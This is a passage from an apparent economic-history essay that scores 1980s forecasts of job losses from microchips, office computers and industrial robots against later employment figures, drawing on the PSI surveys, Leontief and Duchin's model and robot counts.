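| United States | 5.8 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Unemployment rose in all four countries in the early 1980s. It then fell back fully in Britain and the United States, though a second recession interrupted the fall in Britain. It stayed high in France and West Germany.

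The next table compares these series with the forecasts that can be converted to a national rate. A plus sign means that the forecast was too high. The no-change column gives the error from assuming that the 1979 rate would last. Accounts differ on when Jenkins and Sherman expected their five million, so the table gives an error for each of the three dates.

| Forecast | Forecast rate | Actual rate | Error in points | No-change error | Verdict |
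|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warwick, Britain, 1982 | 10% | 10.7% | −0.7 | −5.3 | Borne out |
| ASTMS paper, Britain, 1985 | 15% | 11.4% | +3.6 | −6.0 | Wrong |
| ASTMS paper, Britain, 1991 | 20% | 8.9% | +11.1 | −3.5 | Wrong |
| Jenkins and Sherman, Britain, 1990 | about 19% | 7.1% | about +12 | −1.7 | Wrong |
| The same, mid-1990s | about 19% | 8.6% | about +10 | −3.2 | Wrong |
| The same, 2000 | about 19% | 5.4% | about +14 | 0 | Wrong |
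| Prognos, West Germany, 1990 | 12% | 7.2% | +4.8 | −3.4 | Wrong |
| Carré and Le Moigne, France, 1985 | 22.5% | about 9% | about +13 | about −4 | Wrong |

The pessimists did best over short periods, such as the six years from 1979 to 1985. The ASTMS unemployment forecast for 1985 was too high, but it was closer than the no-change forecast and slightly closer than the trend forecast, which was four points too low. For 1991, the ASTMS forecast was off by 11 points and the trend forecast by half a point.

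Jenkins and Sherman expected 21.3 million jobs in 1983, and official counts found about 21 million employees, so the losses came slightly faster than they had forecast. They were also right about the figure but wrong about the cause, as the factory surveys and the recession show. They forecast a further fall to 18.6 million jobs in 1993 and 17.1 million in 2003, but the actual numbers were about 21.5 million and 25 million.

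Zeman's summary gives no cause for the unemployment that Warwick predicted, so the forecast counts as correct based on its figure alone. Anyone who quoted it as a forecast about microchips was wrong about the cause, though the figure was right.

France had roughly 2.4 million unemployed in 1985, much closer to the statistics institute's most pessimistic projection than to the 5.4 million that Carré and Le Moigne had calculated but rightly doubted.

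Prognos is the most informative case because it projected unemployment both with and without microelectronics. West German firms adopted the technology, yet unemployment in 1990 was 7.2 per cent, nearer to the 4 per cent projected without microelectronics than to the 12 per cent projected with it. The projected effect of eight percentage points looks far too large, although microelectronics may still have eliminated some jobs, since other parts of the projection could also have been wrong.

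Economists who blamed slow growth instead of machines also predicted too much unemployment. The Sussex manpower researchers expected 4.8 million unemployed in 1990 if the British economy grew by 2.5 per cent a year. It grew at about that rate over the 1980s, but about two million people were unemployed in 1990.

The optimists' record was also mixed. Hayman expected services to keep absorbing displaced workers for about 15 years if Britain stayed competitive. Service employment did grow by more than two million between 1978 and 1990, when Ray had thought a loss of 1.25 million possible. But unemployment was still about 10 per cent in 1993, at the end of Hayman's period, and did not return to its 1979 rate until 2000. It is fair to say that her forecast was borne out late, though this is generous because she gave no number. BLS assumed 4 per cent unemployment in the United States for 1985,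 which was 3.2 points too low. Golding's forecast cannot be tested because it included no figure.

Employment also grew over the whole period. In Britain it rose from about 25 million people in 1979 to about 27.5 million in 2000, and in the United States from 97 million in 1980 to roughly 135 million in 2000. Any forecaster who expected machines to reduce the number of jobs was wrong about both countries.

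### The surveys of British factories

National figures cannot show how many of the job losses in the early 1980s were caused by microchips. The Policy Studies Institute (PSI), an independent research body in London, tried to find out by asking factories. Forecasters in 1978 had no similar survey to work from. *Diffusion Of Microelectronics And Advanced Manufacturing Technology* (Vickery and Northcott, 1995) notes that few comprehensive national surveys of the technology's spread or effects existed until the early 1980s.

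PSI surveyed British manufacturing in 1981, 1983 and 1985. The 1985 sample was 1,200 factories, chosen to represent the full range of the industry. Bowie and Bollard (1987) describe the method in *The Diffusion of Microelectronics through New Zealand Manufacturing*. They kept PSI's sample design and questions wherever they could, and asked factories already using microelectronics roughly how many jobs they had gained or lost, overall, as a direct result of it in the past two years or so.

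Bowie and Bollard also reproduced PSI's British results for 1983 to 1985:

| Effect on the factory's jobs | Chips in its products | Chips in its production processes | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net increase | 13% | 6% | 8% |
| No change | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| Net decrease | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| Don't know or no answer | 3% | 6% | 5% |

Factories that lost jobs outnumbered those that gained them by more than two to one, but most managers reported no change. A factory that put chips into its products was twice as likely to add jobs as one that used them to run its machines, presumably because a better product can win new customers. These figures count factories, so they don't show how many jobs were gained or lost. They also include factories that only intended to use the technology, which probably raises the share reporting no change.

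PSI estimated that new technology accounted for only 5 per cent of the jobs lost in British manufacturing since 1981, or between 15,000 and 20,000 a year, according to *Technology accepted by British, says survey* (1985), an account of the findings in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Those figures imply total losses of 300,000 to 400,000 manufacturing jobs a year. Over four years, new technology would have removed at most 80,000 jobs, at a time when unemployment was more than 1.5 million higher than in 1978.

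The New Zealand results were milder. Of 256 factories that used microelectronics or planned to, 13 per cent reported a net gain in jobs between 1984 and 1986, and 15 per cent reported a net loss. Bowie and Bollard concluded that the "massive job losses predicted in the past" had not happened.

These surveys could easily have missed some job losses. A factory that had closed because a competitor automated first could not respond. Bowie and Bollard recognised a milder version of this, in which firms without the technology lose customers and lay off staff. Under PSI's question, the losing firm would not report those job losses as caused by microchips, and the winning firm might report a gain. If the winning firm was in Japan, the British survey would not include it.

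The survey could also miss hiring that microchips made unnecessary, since a manager who doubled output with the same staff could truthfully report no change. It also left out offices, banks and shops, where Nora and Minc had expected much of the effect.

Some omissions had the opposite effect, because the survey did not count new jobs elsewhere in the economy. Bowie and Bollard thought these jobs would tend to offset the direct losses, though perhaps too late or too far away, even in another country, to help the people who had lost their jobs.

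The 5 per cent figure is therefore a rough estimate of direct losses in factories that survived, but it would have to be far too low for the pessimists' explanation to be right. Even if the true number were five times as high, at 75,000 to 100,000 jobs a year, microchips would account for only a quarter of the jobs lost in manufacturing.

### Interest rates, the pound, oil and imports

The recession explains the timing much better than the microchip does. The American automation commission's arithmetic of 1966 shows how quickly a recession can raise unemployment. If the workforce grows by 0.5 per cent a year, output per hour grows by 1.5 per cent and hours per worker fall by 0.5 per cent, output has to grow by 1.5 per cent to keep unemployment steady. If output falls by 2 per cent instead, it is 3.5 points short, and about 3.5 per cent of the workforce loses its work within a year. British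 output fell in both 1980 and 1981.

Government policy was part of the reason. The Bank of England raised its main lending rate to 17 per cent in November 1979 to bring down inflation, which made it expensive for firms to borrow or hold stocks. High rates also drew money into sterling. Britain was becoming a large oil producer just as the oil price jumped, and this pushed the pound up further. The pound rose from an average of about $1.90 in 1978 to about $2.40 in late 1980. For an American buyer, a British machine still priced at £1,000 went from $1,900 to $2,400, while imports became cheaper in Britain.

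Economists still disagree about how much of the pound's rise came from oil and how much from interest rates. The answer has little bearing on whether microchips caused the unemployment, because either could close factories that had no microchips. In 1978 only about 5 per cent of British manufacturing firms were doing anything with microprocessors, and so few users seem unlikely to have caused a collapse in employment that began within two years.

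American evidence points the same way. In *An evaluation of BLS' projections of 1980 industry employment*, Tschetter examined the errors in three sets of projections and found that BLS had not anticipated the recession of 1980, the oil price rises or the influx of foreign steel and cars. Employment in the motor industry fell by 20 per cent between 1979 and 1980, far too fast for a change in production methods to have caused it.

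The largest error Tschetter reports also counts most against the pessimists. The projections published in 1970 put American output in 1980 about 17 per cent too high, mostly because BLS had expected workers to become much more productive than they did. If machines had been replacing people across the economy, output per hour should have grown faster. Instead, its growth slowed sharply between 1975 and 1979. Energy prices and the number of inexperienced workers contributed to the slowdown, and such factors could have hidden a small productivity gain from microchips, but hardly a large one.

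Unemployment fell during the recovery, although firms kept using microchips. American unemployment reached nearly 11 per cent in late 1982, after the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates to around 20 per cent, and fell to about 7 per cent by 1985, after rates came down. British unemployment fell by more than four points between 1985 and 1990. If microchips had been the main cause of the high unemployment, it should have kept rising as they spread.

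The countries with the most automation did not have the most unemployment. According to The Press, PSI put the share of factories using new technology at more than 80 per cent in Japan, 50.5 per cent in West Germany, 46.9 per cent in Britain and 38.1 per cent in France. Japanese unemployment was below 3 per cent. France had the lowest share and some of the most persistent unemployment.

### What the pessimists could reply

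A pessimist could draw the opposite conclusion from those figures. Japan may have had little unemployment because its automated factories were taking customers from French and British ones, which is what Zeman meant by "exporting unemployment". If so, foreign competition and microchips are partly the same cause, and economists who list them separately will understate the effect of microchips.

This argument is partly right, particularly for industries such as consumer electronics, but it cannot explain most of the rise in unemployment. Competition from Japan also reflected wages, management and the exchange rate. American firms faced the same Japanese rivals, yet the United States still added tens of millions of jobs. The argument also differs from the one in *The Collapse of Work*, because if it were right, a country could protect its jobs by automating faster.

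A better reply is that the unemployment rate left out many people who had stopped working, and that governments had encouraged some of them to stop. Britain's Job Release Scheme paid older workers to leave early if their employers took on unemployed people. In 1987 it was still open to men aged 64, women aged 59 and disabled men aged 60 to 64, according to the leaflets listed in the Department of Employment's *Employment Gazette* (1987). France lowered its normal retirement age to 60 in the early 1980s and paid for early retirement on a much larger scale. The share of French men aged 55 to 64 in the labour force fell from about 70 per cent in the late 1970s to little more than 40 per cent by the mid-1990s.

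In Britain, the number of people receiving long-term invalidity benefit more than doubled between 1979 and the mid-1990s, an increase of roughly a million. Health alone can't explain the rise, and many claimants lived in districts that had lost their mines, steelworks and shipyards.

Britain had just under three million unemployed in 1993. Adding all of the extra claimants brings the total to about four million, which is the figure most favourable to the pessimists. This is much closer than the official figure to the 5.3 million that Jenkins and Sherman's table implies for that year, but still more than a million below it. Four million is also too high, because some of the new claimants would have been too ill to work in any economy.

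Counting this hidden unemployment raises the estimate of job losses more than it changes the explanation for them. Coal mines and shipyards closed mainly because of falling demand, cheaper foreign producers and decisions about subsidies. New machinery reduced the number of miners a pit needed, but most of the men who moved onto disability benefit had not lost their jobs because of microprocessors.

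French unemployment is harder to attribute to the recession, because it stayed between about 8 and 10 per cent from the mid-1980s to 2000. This fits Nora and Minc's warning about forgone hiring, but it also fits explanations based on high interest rates, payroll taxes, minimum wages and the cost of dismissing staff. Economists still disagree about how much each of these mattered, and the national figures cannot separate their effects from those of forgone hiring. The microchip is unlikely to have been the main cause, though, because American firms used it at least as heavily and American unemployment was 4 per cent in 2000.

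## What happened to office jobs?

The number of office jobs kept growing for about two decades after forecasters began warning about microchips, and then it fell. At the 1980 census the United States had about 18.8 million clerical workers, a group that includes secretaries, telephone operators, postal clerks, bank tellers and cashiers. By 2000 it had about 22.6 million, but over the same period their share of all jobs fell from 19.3 to 17.4 per cent.

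According to *Technological change and employment* (1987), some experts predicted large losses of clerical jobs when computers first reached American offices in the mid-1950s, before the microchip. Clerical employment then rose for three decades, growing by about 85 per cent between 1960 and 1980. Paperwork grew faster than computers could reduce it, and managers began asking for reports that would have cost too much to prepare by hand.

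In 1981 *Business Week* reported that automation would eventually affect 38 million of the 50 million US white-collar jobs. *Unionized or Computerized* (Hanauer, 1981) repeated the figure to trade unionists. The estimate can't be tested because it gave no date and counted jobs affected rather than jobs lost.

### Leontief and Duchin's model

Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin of New York University produced the most elaborate forecast of office employment in 1984. Leontief had won the Nobel prize in economics for input-output analysis, which traces what each industry buys from every other. The calculation runs as follows:

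1. Take as given the final goods and services that people will buy. Leontief and Duchin used a BLS projection.
2. Work out how much each industry must produce, including what it supplies to other industries.
3. Multiply each industry's output by its labour coefficients, which are the numbers of workers it needs in each of 53 occupations per unit of output.
4. Change the coefficients as computers spread, and repeat for later years.

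In symbols, let y be final demand, x the output of each industry, A the inputs that each industry needs per unit of output, and L the labour coefficients. Then

x = Ax + y, so x = (I − A)⁻¹y, and workers needed = Lx.

Leontief and Duchin also made investment in new machines depend on how fast output was growing.

Suppose customers want 100 units of insurance and each unit takes two clerks, so insurers need 200 clerks. After computerisation, each unit takes one clerk and a tenth of a unit of computing equipment, and each unit of equipment takes three workers to make. Insurers now need 100 clerks and 10 units of equipment, which take 30 workers to make, so supplying the same insurance takes 70 fewer people in total.

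Barron and Curnow's method could not count those 30 new jobs. In the American model, customers still buy 100 units of insurance, however cheap it becomes. Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori (1987), in *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment*, identified this missing response to lower prices as a drawback of both that model and an earlier Austrian one.

Leontief and Duchin set the coefficients by judgement. They assumed that 70 per cent of typists would have word processors by 1990 and that a word processor would save 80 per cent of a typist's time. Of every 100 typists, the 30 without word processors would still be needed, but 14 with them could do the work of the other 70, for a total of 44. The savings were smaller for secretaries because most of them typed for only part of the day. For secretaries, typists and stenographers together, they assumed that a given amount of work would take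 65 per cent as much labour in 1990 as in 1977, and 45 per cent as much in 2000.

Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, thought Leontief and Duchin's figure of an 80 per cent labour saving from word processors was far too high. It came from a trade magazine and was the highest of the estimates Leontief and Duchin cited; others put the saving at 50 or 20 per cent. Leontief and Duchin had also assumed that word processors would create no lasting extra work, which Hunt and Hunt called "untenable". Finally, they had ignored the size of firms, although an office with only one secretary cannot cut its secretarial staff by 80 per cent.

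Leontief and Duchin ran four scenarios:

| Scenario | Technology after 1980 | Final demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No further automation | BLS projection |
| 2 | Computers spread gradually | BLS projection |
| 3 | Computers spread faster | BLS projection |
| 4 | As in scenario 3 | Reduced until the available workforce can meet it |

In December 1985, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) examined the results in *Automation of America's offices*. The report's comparison below shows how many more or fewer workers the economy would need in scenario 3 than in scenario 1.

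| Group | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | +5.5% | +21.5% |
| Managers | −13.9% | −41% |
| Clerical workers | −32.4% | −45% |
| All workers | −8.4% | −11.4% |

These figures are differences from a hypothetical economy without automation. Even in scenario 3, total employment in 2000 would be 76 per cent higher than in 1978, and the economy would need more workers than the country was likely to have. Because of this expected shortage, Leontief and Duchin had to cut final demand in 2000 by 17.8 per cent in scenario 4. They concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy adjusted smoothly.

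They were more worried about a mismatch of skills. If people kept training for the jobs of 1978, more than five million clerical workers and 744,000 managers could be out of work in 1990 while a similar number of other jobs went unfilled. Only about seven million Americans in all occupations were unemployed in 1990, so a surplus of that size did not appear.

### Clerks and managers in 2000

Leontief and Duchin's projected shares of employment can be compared with what happened:

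| Group | 1978 | Projected for 2000 | Actual, about 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical workers | 17.8% | 11.4% | 17.4% with cashiers, about 14% without |
| Managers | 9.5% | 7.2% | about 14% |
| Professionals and technicians | 15.6% | 19.8% | about 20% |

Leontief and Duchin's projection for professionals was very close, but their projection for clerical workers was too low. The fairer comparison for the clerical projection is 17.4 per cent, which includes cashiers, because Leontief and Duchin counted them as clerks. Assuming no change from 1978 would have been more accurate than their clerical projection.

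Part of the error came from how the model treated jobs outside offices. Leontief and Duchin wanted to isolate the effect of computers, so they allowed no other kind of technical progress. Farms in the model therefore had to hire more people to grow more food. Hunt and Hunt calculated that the model's number of farmers and farm workers rose by nearly 46 per cent between 1982 and 1995. Extra workers like these raised total employment and so reduced the clerical share.

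The managers' share of employment is a better test than the clerks' share of how Leontief and Duchin thought computers would change offices. The clerks' share could fall for several reasons, including the growth of hospitals and restaurants. But forecasters who saw managers mainly as people who pass on and check information expected computers to replace many of them, while anyone who expected easier access to information to make managers more useful would have predicted more of them. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Occupational Employment Trends, 1959–2007*, managers rose from 10 per cent of American employment in 1979 to 14.3 per cent in 1999. Leontief and Duchin had projected a fall, and the actual share was about twice their projection. OTA also expected firms to need fewer supervisors and junior managers for a given amount of work.

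Some of the new managers may have been clerks with better titles. A revision of the job classifications in 1983 also cut the managers' share from 12.6 to 11.1 per cent in a single year, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Changes of occupational employment shares in 1982–1983 and 2002–2003*. But neither effect is large enough to explain an error of seven points.

### Secretaries and typists

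The number of Americans working as secretaries, stenographers or typists fell from about 4.9 million in 1983 to about 4 million in 1995 and 3.3 million in 2000. Leontief and Duchin had projected a fall between 1982 and 1995, but of only 7 per cent. The BLS had projected that the number of secretaries would grow by 30 per cent over the same years.

A bolder forecast of the period was that eight in ten secretarial jobs would disappear. That had not happened by 2000, and it still hasn't. BLS now counts secretaries together with administrative assistants, and the combined group shrank only from about 3.9 million in 2000 to about 3.4 million in the mid-2020s. Typist jobs did decline that much, but later than predicted. They fell from about a million in 1980 to 300,000 in 2000 and 40,000 in the mid-2020s.

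The two occupations diverged because typing was only part of a secretary's job. Lumen Learning's *Computer Technology Increases the Demand for Some Workers* compares two editions of the US government's careers handbook. In 1976 most secretaries typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. By 2000 the handbook described the role as having "greatly evolved" with office automation.

In *The Employment Implications of Computers and Telecommunications Technology*, Peitchinis (1981) examined seven Canadian offices, most of them in the oil industry. Secretaries there who no longer had to type were becoming research assistants and administrators. One word processor could do the work of four or five typists, yet the number of secretaries and typists had not fallen, because demand for office work was growing faster than efficiency.

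Peitchinis recognised that all seven offices belonged to fast-growing organisations. In an insurance company where demand had grown more slowly, a new computer network cut clerical, typing and secretarial employment by about 30 per cent. The company expected to restore the jobs as business caught up. The idea that growing demand protects office jobs fits the early 1980s reasonably well, but it holds only while demand grows faster than productivity. For typing, it eventually stopped doing so, as managers and professionals got their own computers and typed their own letters. Few forecasters had foreseen this when they assumed that a typist would work five times as fast.

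### Telephone operators and postal workers

Telephone companies began replacing operators with automatic exchanges long before the microchip, and operators' share of American employment had been falling since 1950. In 1982 the companies employed about 146,000 central office and directory assistance operators. According to Hunt and Hunt, BLS projected 130,000 for 1995, but by 2000 there were about 54,000. Canadian telephone managers told Peitchinis that rising demand would restore employment to its old level, but they were wrong.

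Switchboard operators, who answered calls for hotels, hospitals and other firms, lasted longer. BLS expected their number to grow from 170,000 to 211,000 by 1995. There were about 260,000 in 2000, though that count includes answering services. Recorded menus and direct lines then replaced most of them. By the mid-2020s, fewer than 50,000 remained, along with about 5,000 telephone company operators.

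Computers at first increased postal work, the reverse of what people had feared. Nora and Minc expected electronic messages gradually to replace business and government mail, and BLS projected 18 per cent fewer American postal clerks by 1995. But companies used computers to print bills, bank statements and advertisements addressed to each customer. American mail volume roughly doubled between 1980 and 2000. The US Postal Service's permanent staff grew to almost 800,000 in 1999 and has since fallen to about 530,000. French letter volumes peaked at about 18 billion a year around 2008 and had fallen by about two-thirds by the early 2020s. Nora and Minc were right that mail would decline, but the decline took thirty years to begin, and they had said they could not predict its pace.

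### Bank tellers and the cash machine

The cash machine does a large part of what a bank teller did in 1980, so tellers looked like obvious victims. The United States had about 100,000 cash machines in 1990 and 400,000 in 2010. The number of tellers nevertheless held up:

| Year | Bank tellers in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1982 | 472,000 |
| Mid-1990s | about 550,000 |
| 2000 | about 500,000 |
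| 2006 to 2008 | about 600,000 |
| 2018 | about 470,000 |
| 2025 | about 340,000 |

The economist James Bessen found that a typical urban bank branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches had become cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them to compete for customers, raising the number of urban branches by 43 per cent. The tellers who remained spent more of their time selling loans and other services.

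By these figures, new branches made up for about four-fifths of the teller jobs lost to the machines, though people often tell the story as if they had more than made up for them. A hundred branches with 20 tellers each employ 2,000 people. With 13 tellers each, the same branches would employ 1,300. Expanding to 143 branches raises that to 1,859, which is 7 per cent fewer than the original 2,000.

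Looser regulation contributed to the expansion, along with cheaper branches. States had long restricted where banks could open branches, but they relaxed those rules during the 1980s and 1990s. A 1994 federal law also made it easier for banks to operate across state lines. If the old restrictions had stayed, teller numbers might have fallen a decade or more earlier.

Leontief and Duchin projected 404,000 bank tellers for 1995, about a quarter too few. BLS projected 613,000, too many but closer. Teller employment fell when customers began to bank on their computers and telephones and no longer needed branches. Banks closed 19 per cent of American branches between 2014 and 2024, according to a Federal Reserve study quoted in eSkill's *Bank teller hiring in 2026*.

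The Bureau of Labor Statistics has also underestimated the decline in bank tellers. In 2018 it expected their number to fall 12 per cent by 2028, according to the bureau's *Tellers*, but by 2025 the number had already fallen by more than a quarter. The bureau now expects it to fall another 13 per cent by 2035.

### Banks and insurers in Europe

Nora and Minc's figure of up to 30 per cent for French banks and insurers referred mostly to hiring that would not take place, so it should be checked against hiring rather than cuts in staff. The rapid growth in bank staff stopped in the 1980s, and numbers fell slowly in the 1990s while the banks handled far more transactions. Employment in insurance did not collapse either. Nora and Minc's expectation that rapid hiring would end came true, but the retold version, in which 30 per cent of employees would leave, was wrong.

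The claim that computers saved 30 per cent can't be tested, because nobody knows how many people the banks would have hired without them. Hiring would have slowed anyway, because the banks were running out of new customers. Fewer than a fifth of French households had a bank account in the mid-1960s, and about nine in ten had one by the early 1980s.

Jenkins and Sherman expected British employment in banking, insurance and finance to fall to 650,000 by 2003, but it was still more than a million that year. Trade unions had used the Siemens study to predict the loss of two million clerical jobs in West Germany, but office employment there grew during the 1980s.

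American researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology made a similar forecast in 1984. They looked at what clerks in banking and insurance did all day and estimated how much time each technology would save. They projected that clerical employment would fall by 22 per cent in insurance and 10 per cent in banking between 1980 and 2000. OTA admired the attention to real tasks but noted that the researchers had barely considered growth in the workload, beyond assuming that both industries would expand by about 3 per cent a year. Banks had about as many tellers in 2000 as in 1980. Because tellers were a large part of banks' clerical staff, the banking forecast could have come true only if other clerical jobs in banks had fallen by much more than 10 per cent.

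### Forecasts that came true late

More than half of the decline in the clerical share came after 2002. Office and administrative workers, excluding cashiers, fell from 17.3 per cent of American employment in 1983 to 14.0 per cent in 2002, a drop of 3.3 points, according to the Economic Policy Institute. Under a new classification, the share was 14.4 per cent in 2003. By 2025 it had fallen 4.3 points to 10.1 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Leontief and Duchin had projected a fall of 6.4 points by 2000. If the decline after 2003 had been steady, the total fall would have reached that size by about 2019.

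Computers were probably a major cause of the later decline, though the 2008 recession and the movement of office work abroad contributed. Between 2007 and 2013 the United States lost almost two million clerical jobs and gained 387,000 managers, according to The Globe and Mail's *Clerks and Cashiers* (2013). The Upjohn Institute's *Employers ask more of office and administrative support workers* describes a study in which Marcus Dillender and Eliza Forsythe used job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016 to compare local labour markets where employers asked for more or less office technology. A one-standard-deviation increase in the use of office technology reduced employment in office support jobs by about one percentage point, while total employment rose, according to the abstract in Job Market Monitor's *Future of work computerization of white collar jobs* (2019).

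The decline has not been steady. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of office and administrative workers rose from 15.8 million in 2024 to 16.4 million in 2025. One year of survey data is weak evidence of a recovery, however.

The table scores the main office forecasts at their own dates and then gives the position in 2000 and in the mid-2020s.

| Forecast | Verdict at its own date | 2000 | Mid-2020s |
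|---|---|---|---|
| Nora and Minc: French banks stop hiring rapidly, by about 1988 | Borne out | Still true | Still true |
| Nora and Minc: computers save up to 30% of bank staff | Untestable | Untestable | Untestable |
| Nora and Minc: electronic messages replace business mail, no date | Untestable | Mail near its peak | Largely happened |
| Jenkins and Sherman: 650,000 jobs in British finance, 2003 | Wrong | Over a million jobs | Over a million jobs |
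| Eight in ten secretaries go, no date | Untestable | Wrong | Wrong, but true of typists |
| BLS: 30% more secretaries, 1995 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Leontief and Duchin: 18% fewer bank tellers, 1995 | Wrong | Wrong | Borne out late |
| Leontief and Duchin: clerical share of 11.4%, 2000 | Wrong | Wrong | Borne out late |
| Leontief and Duchin: managers' share of 7.2%, 2000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
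| OTA: office jobs grow more slowly, then perhaps decline, 1985 to 2000 and after | Borne out | Growth had slowed | Decline had come |

A forecast that comes true 15 to 25 years late got the direction right, but it should still count as wrong for anyone who had to act on the date. Someone who left school at 18 in 1980 and trained as a secretary was 38 in 2000, and secretarial work had remained one of the most common jobs in the country throughout those two decades. It would have been bad advice to tell them to avoid the occupation because it was about to disappear. The same warning would have been useful to a typist much sooner.

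A delay also matters more when the forecast covered a shorter period. Leontief and Duchin looked 11 years ahead and projected 404,000 tellers for 1995. The number did not fall that low until about 2021, so the change took more than three times as long as they expected. By then the main cause was online and mobile banking, which depended on networks and devices that hardly any bank customer had in 1984. Calling such a forecast "borne out late" is generous. If delays of any length were acceptable, the experts who in the 1950s predicted a decline in clerical work would also have been right.

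OTA came closest to the real timing. It thought office jobs would most likely grow more slowly and perhaps, eventually, decline in number. Clerical employment grew by 85 per cent between 1960 and 1980 and by about 20 per cent between 1980 and 2000, and then it fell. But OTA gave no figure or year for the turning point, and advised Congress to improve its employment statistics so that it would notice when the decline began.

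## What happened to factory jobs and robots?

By 1990 American factories had installed far fewer robots than forecasters expected, and robots had eliminated few jobs. Manufacturing employment fell slowly until 2000 and then by a third in ten years, but robots account for only a small part of that fall.

A forecast of jobs lost to robots contains two separate guesses:

jobs removed = robots installed × jobs removed per robot.

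In the early 1980s, journalists and some consultants did not distinguish between the number of jobs each robot would replace and the number of robots there would be, or they gave a number of lost jobs without saying how many robots it would take. The more careful forecasters were roughly right about jobs lost per robot but overestimated the number of robots.

### Robots forecast and robots counted

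Industrial robots in 1980 were programmable arms that welded, sprayed paint or moved parts. According to the U.S. International Trade Commission, about 50,000 were working outside the Communist countries in 1982, 64 per cent of them in Japan and 14 per cent in the United States.

H. Allan Hunt and Timothy Hunt, economists at the Upjohn Institute in Michigan, made the most careful American forecast. Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, started from about 7,000 American robots at the end of 1982 and expected between 50,000 and 100,000 by 1990. They gave a range because small differences in growth compound quickly:

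robots in 1990 = 6,800 × (1 + annual growth rate)⁸.

Growth of 30 per cent a year gives about 55,000 robots, and growth of 40 per cent gives about 100,000. Joseph Engelberger, whose company Unimation was the largest American robot maker, expected 35 per cent.

The actual number was about 37,000 in 1991, according to the Associated Press's *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991). Growth therefore averaged at most 24 per cent a year. The table compares that count with the forecasts Hunt and Hunt collected and with two naive forecasts.

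| Forecaster | Robots in the United States in 1990 | Forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|
| No change from 1982 | 7,000 | 0.2 |
| Same growth as in 1974 to 1982 | about 41,000 | 1.1 |
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000 to 100,000 | 1.4 to 2.7 |
| Robot Institute of America, the trade association | 75,000 to 100,000 | 2.0 to 2.7 |
| Aron, Daiwa Securities | 94,000 to 95,000 | 2.6 |
| Conigliaro, investment analyst | 122,000 | 3.3 |
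| Engelberger, Unimation | 150,000 | 4.1 |
| University of Michigan poll of experts | 150,000 | 4.1 |

Every expert forecast was too high, and the forecast by Engelberger, who sold robots, was among the least accurate. The trend forecast in the second row was more accurate than any of them. It uses an estimate of 1,200 robots in 1974, which *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (Ayres and Miller, 1981) lists among its sources. Counts from the 1970s differ, so the close match is partly luck, but the experts all expected growth to speed up, and it slowed down.

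Car makers were the largest customers for robots, but they dropped their plans when the market turned bad. General Motors had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 by 1990, adding nearly two-thirds of them after 1985. In the late 1980s its joint venture with the Japanese firm Fanuc lost $90 million in orders from car makers, who blamed slow sales and a shortage of cash, the Associated Press reported. Buyers also had to pay for more than the robot itself. In one estimate that Hunt and Hunt reproduce, a robot that loads a machine cost $55,000, but the whole installation, including conveyors, guards, programming and lost production, cost $125,000.

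The Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* said that American manufacturers had plenty of unskilled workers who cost less than robots, while firms in Japan, Sweden and West Germany were short of labour. Many American factories also had old machinery that did not work well with robots.

The United States had about 53,000 robots at work by the end of 1994, according to WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995), so it reached the low end of Hunt and Hunt's range about four years late. It did not reach the 150,000 that Engelberger expected until the mid-2000s. By 2024 it had 393,700, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025).

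### How many workers each robot would replace

Robert Ayres and Steven Miller of Carnegie-Mellon University produced the most quoted figures for job displacement. They asked companies that used robots what share of the jobs in each occupation a robot could do, and 16 replied. For production painters, the answers ranged from 30 to 100 per cent and averaged 44. For assemblers, the average was 10 per cent with the robots then on sale and 30 per cent with future robots that had a crude sense of sight or touch.

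Ayres and Miller multiplied these shares by the number of workers in each occupation and extended the result to all of manufacturing. They estimated that existing robots could eventually replace about one million of eight million factory operatives, and that robots with senses could replace three million. They thought this would take at least twenty years. They called it "conceivable" that robots would replace almost all operatives by 2025.

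This was an exposure estimate, and later accounts inflated it, as they had the Siemens office study's. Levitan and Johnson, in *The future of work* (1982), cited press reports that the Carnegie-Mellon researchers believed existing robots could do nearly seven million factory jobs. Even Hunt and Hunt, who criticised the study for not giving dates, reported its estimate as four million. They apparently added the study's figures of one million and three million, although the larger seems to include the smaller.

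Hunt and Hunt forecast robot sales and estimated job losses from them. They expected robots to remove 100,000 to 200,000 jobs by 1990, or two per robot, and to create 32,000 to 64,000. They expected few dismissals, because enough car workers left voluntarily each year, but they feared that young people would find "more and more factory gates closed". For comparison, they calculated that ordinary productivity growth of 2.1 per cent a year would remove 4.6 million jobs if factories produced no more in 1990 than in 1978. That is at least 23 times as many as they expected robots to remove.

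Their method also rules out some forecasts. Pat Choate warned that robots and foreign production would displace 10 to 15 million factory workers, many of them by the late 1980s. For robots to displace even half that number, each of the 150,000 robots in the highest forecast would have had to replace more than 30 people.

Optimists made the same mistake about the jobs robots would create. Marvin Cetron and Thomas O'Toole predicted 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990, ten times the number of robots in the highest forecast. *Newsweek* printed an estimate that 800,000 people would be making robots. The surviving American robot makers employed 1,345 people in 1989, according to the Commerce Department.

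| Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Choate: 10 to 15 million factory workers displaced, many by the late 1980s | Factory employment fell by less than 2 million between 1979 and 1990 | Wrong |
| Poll by Robotics International, a professional group: 440,000 workers replaced by 1990 | About 37,000 robots, so each would have had to replace 12 people | Wrong |
| Cetron and O'Toole: 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990 | About 37,000 robots to look after | Wrong |
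| *Newsweek*: 800,000 people making robots in 1990 | 1,345 in 1989 | Wrong |
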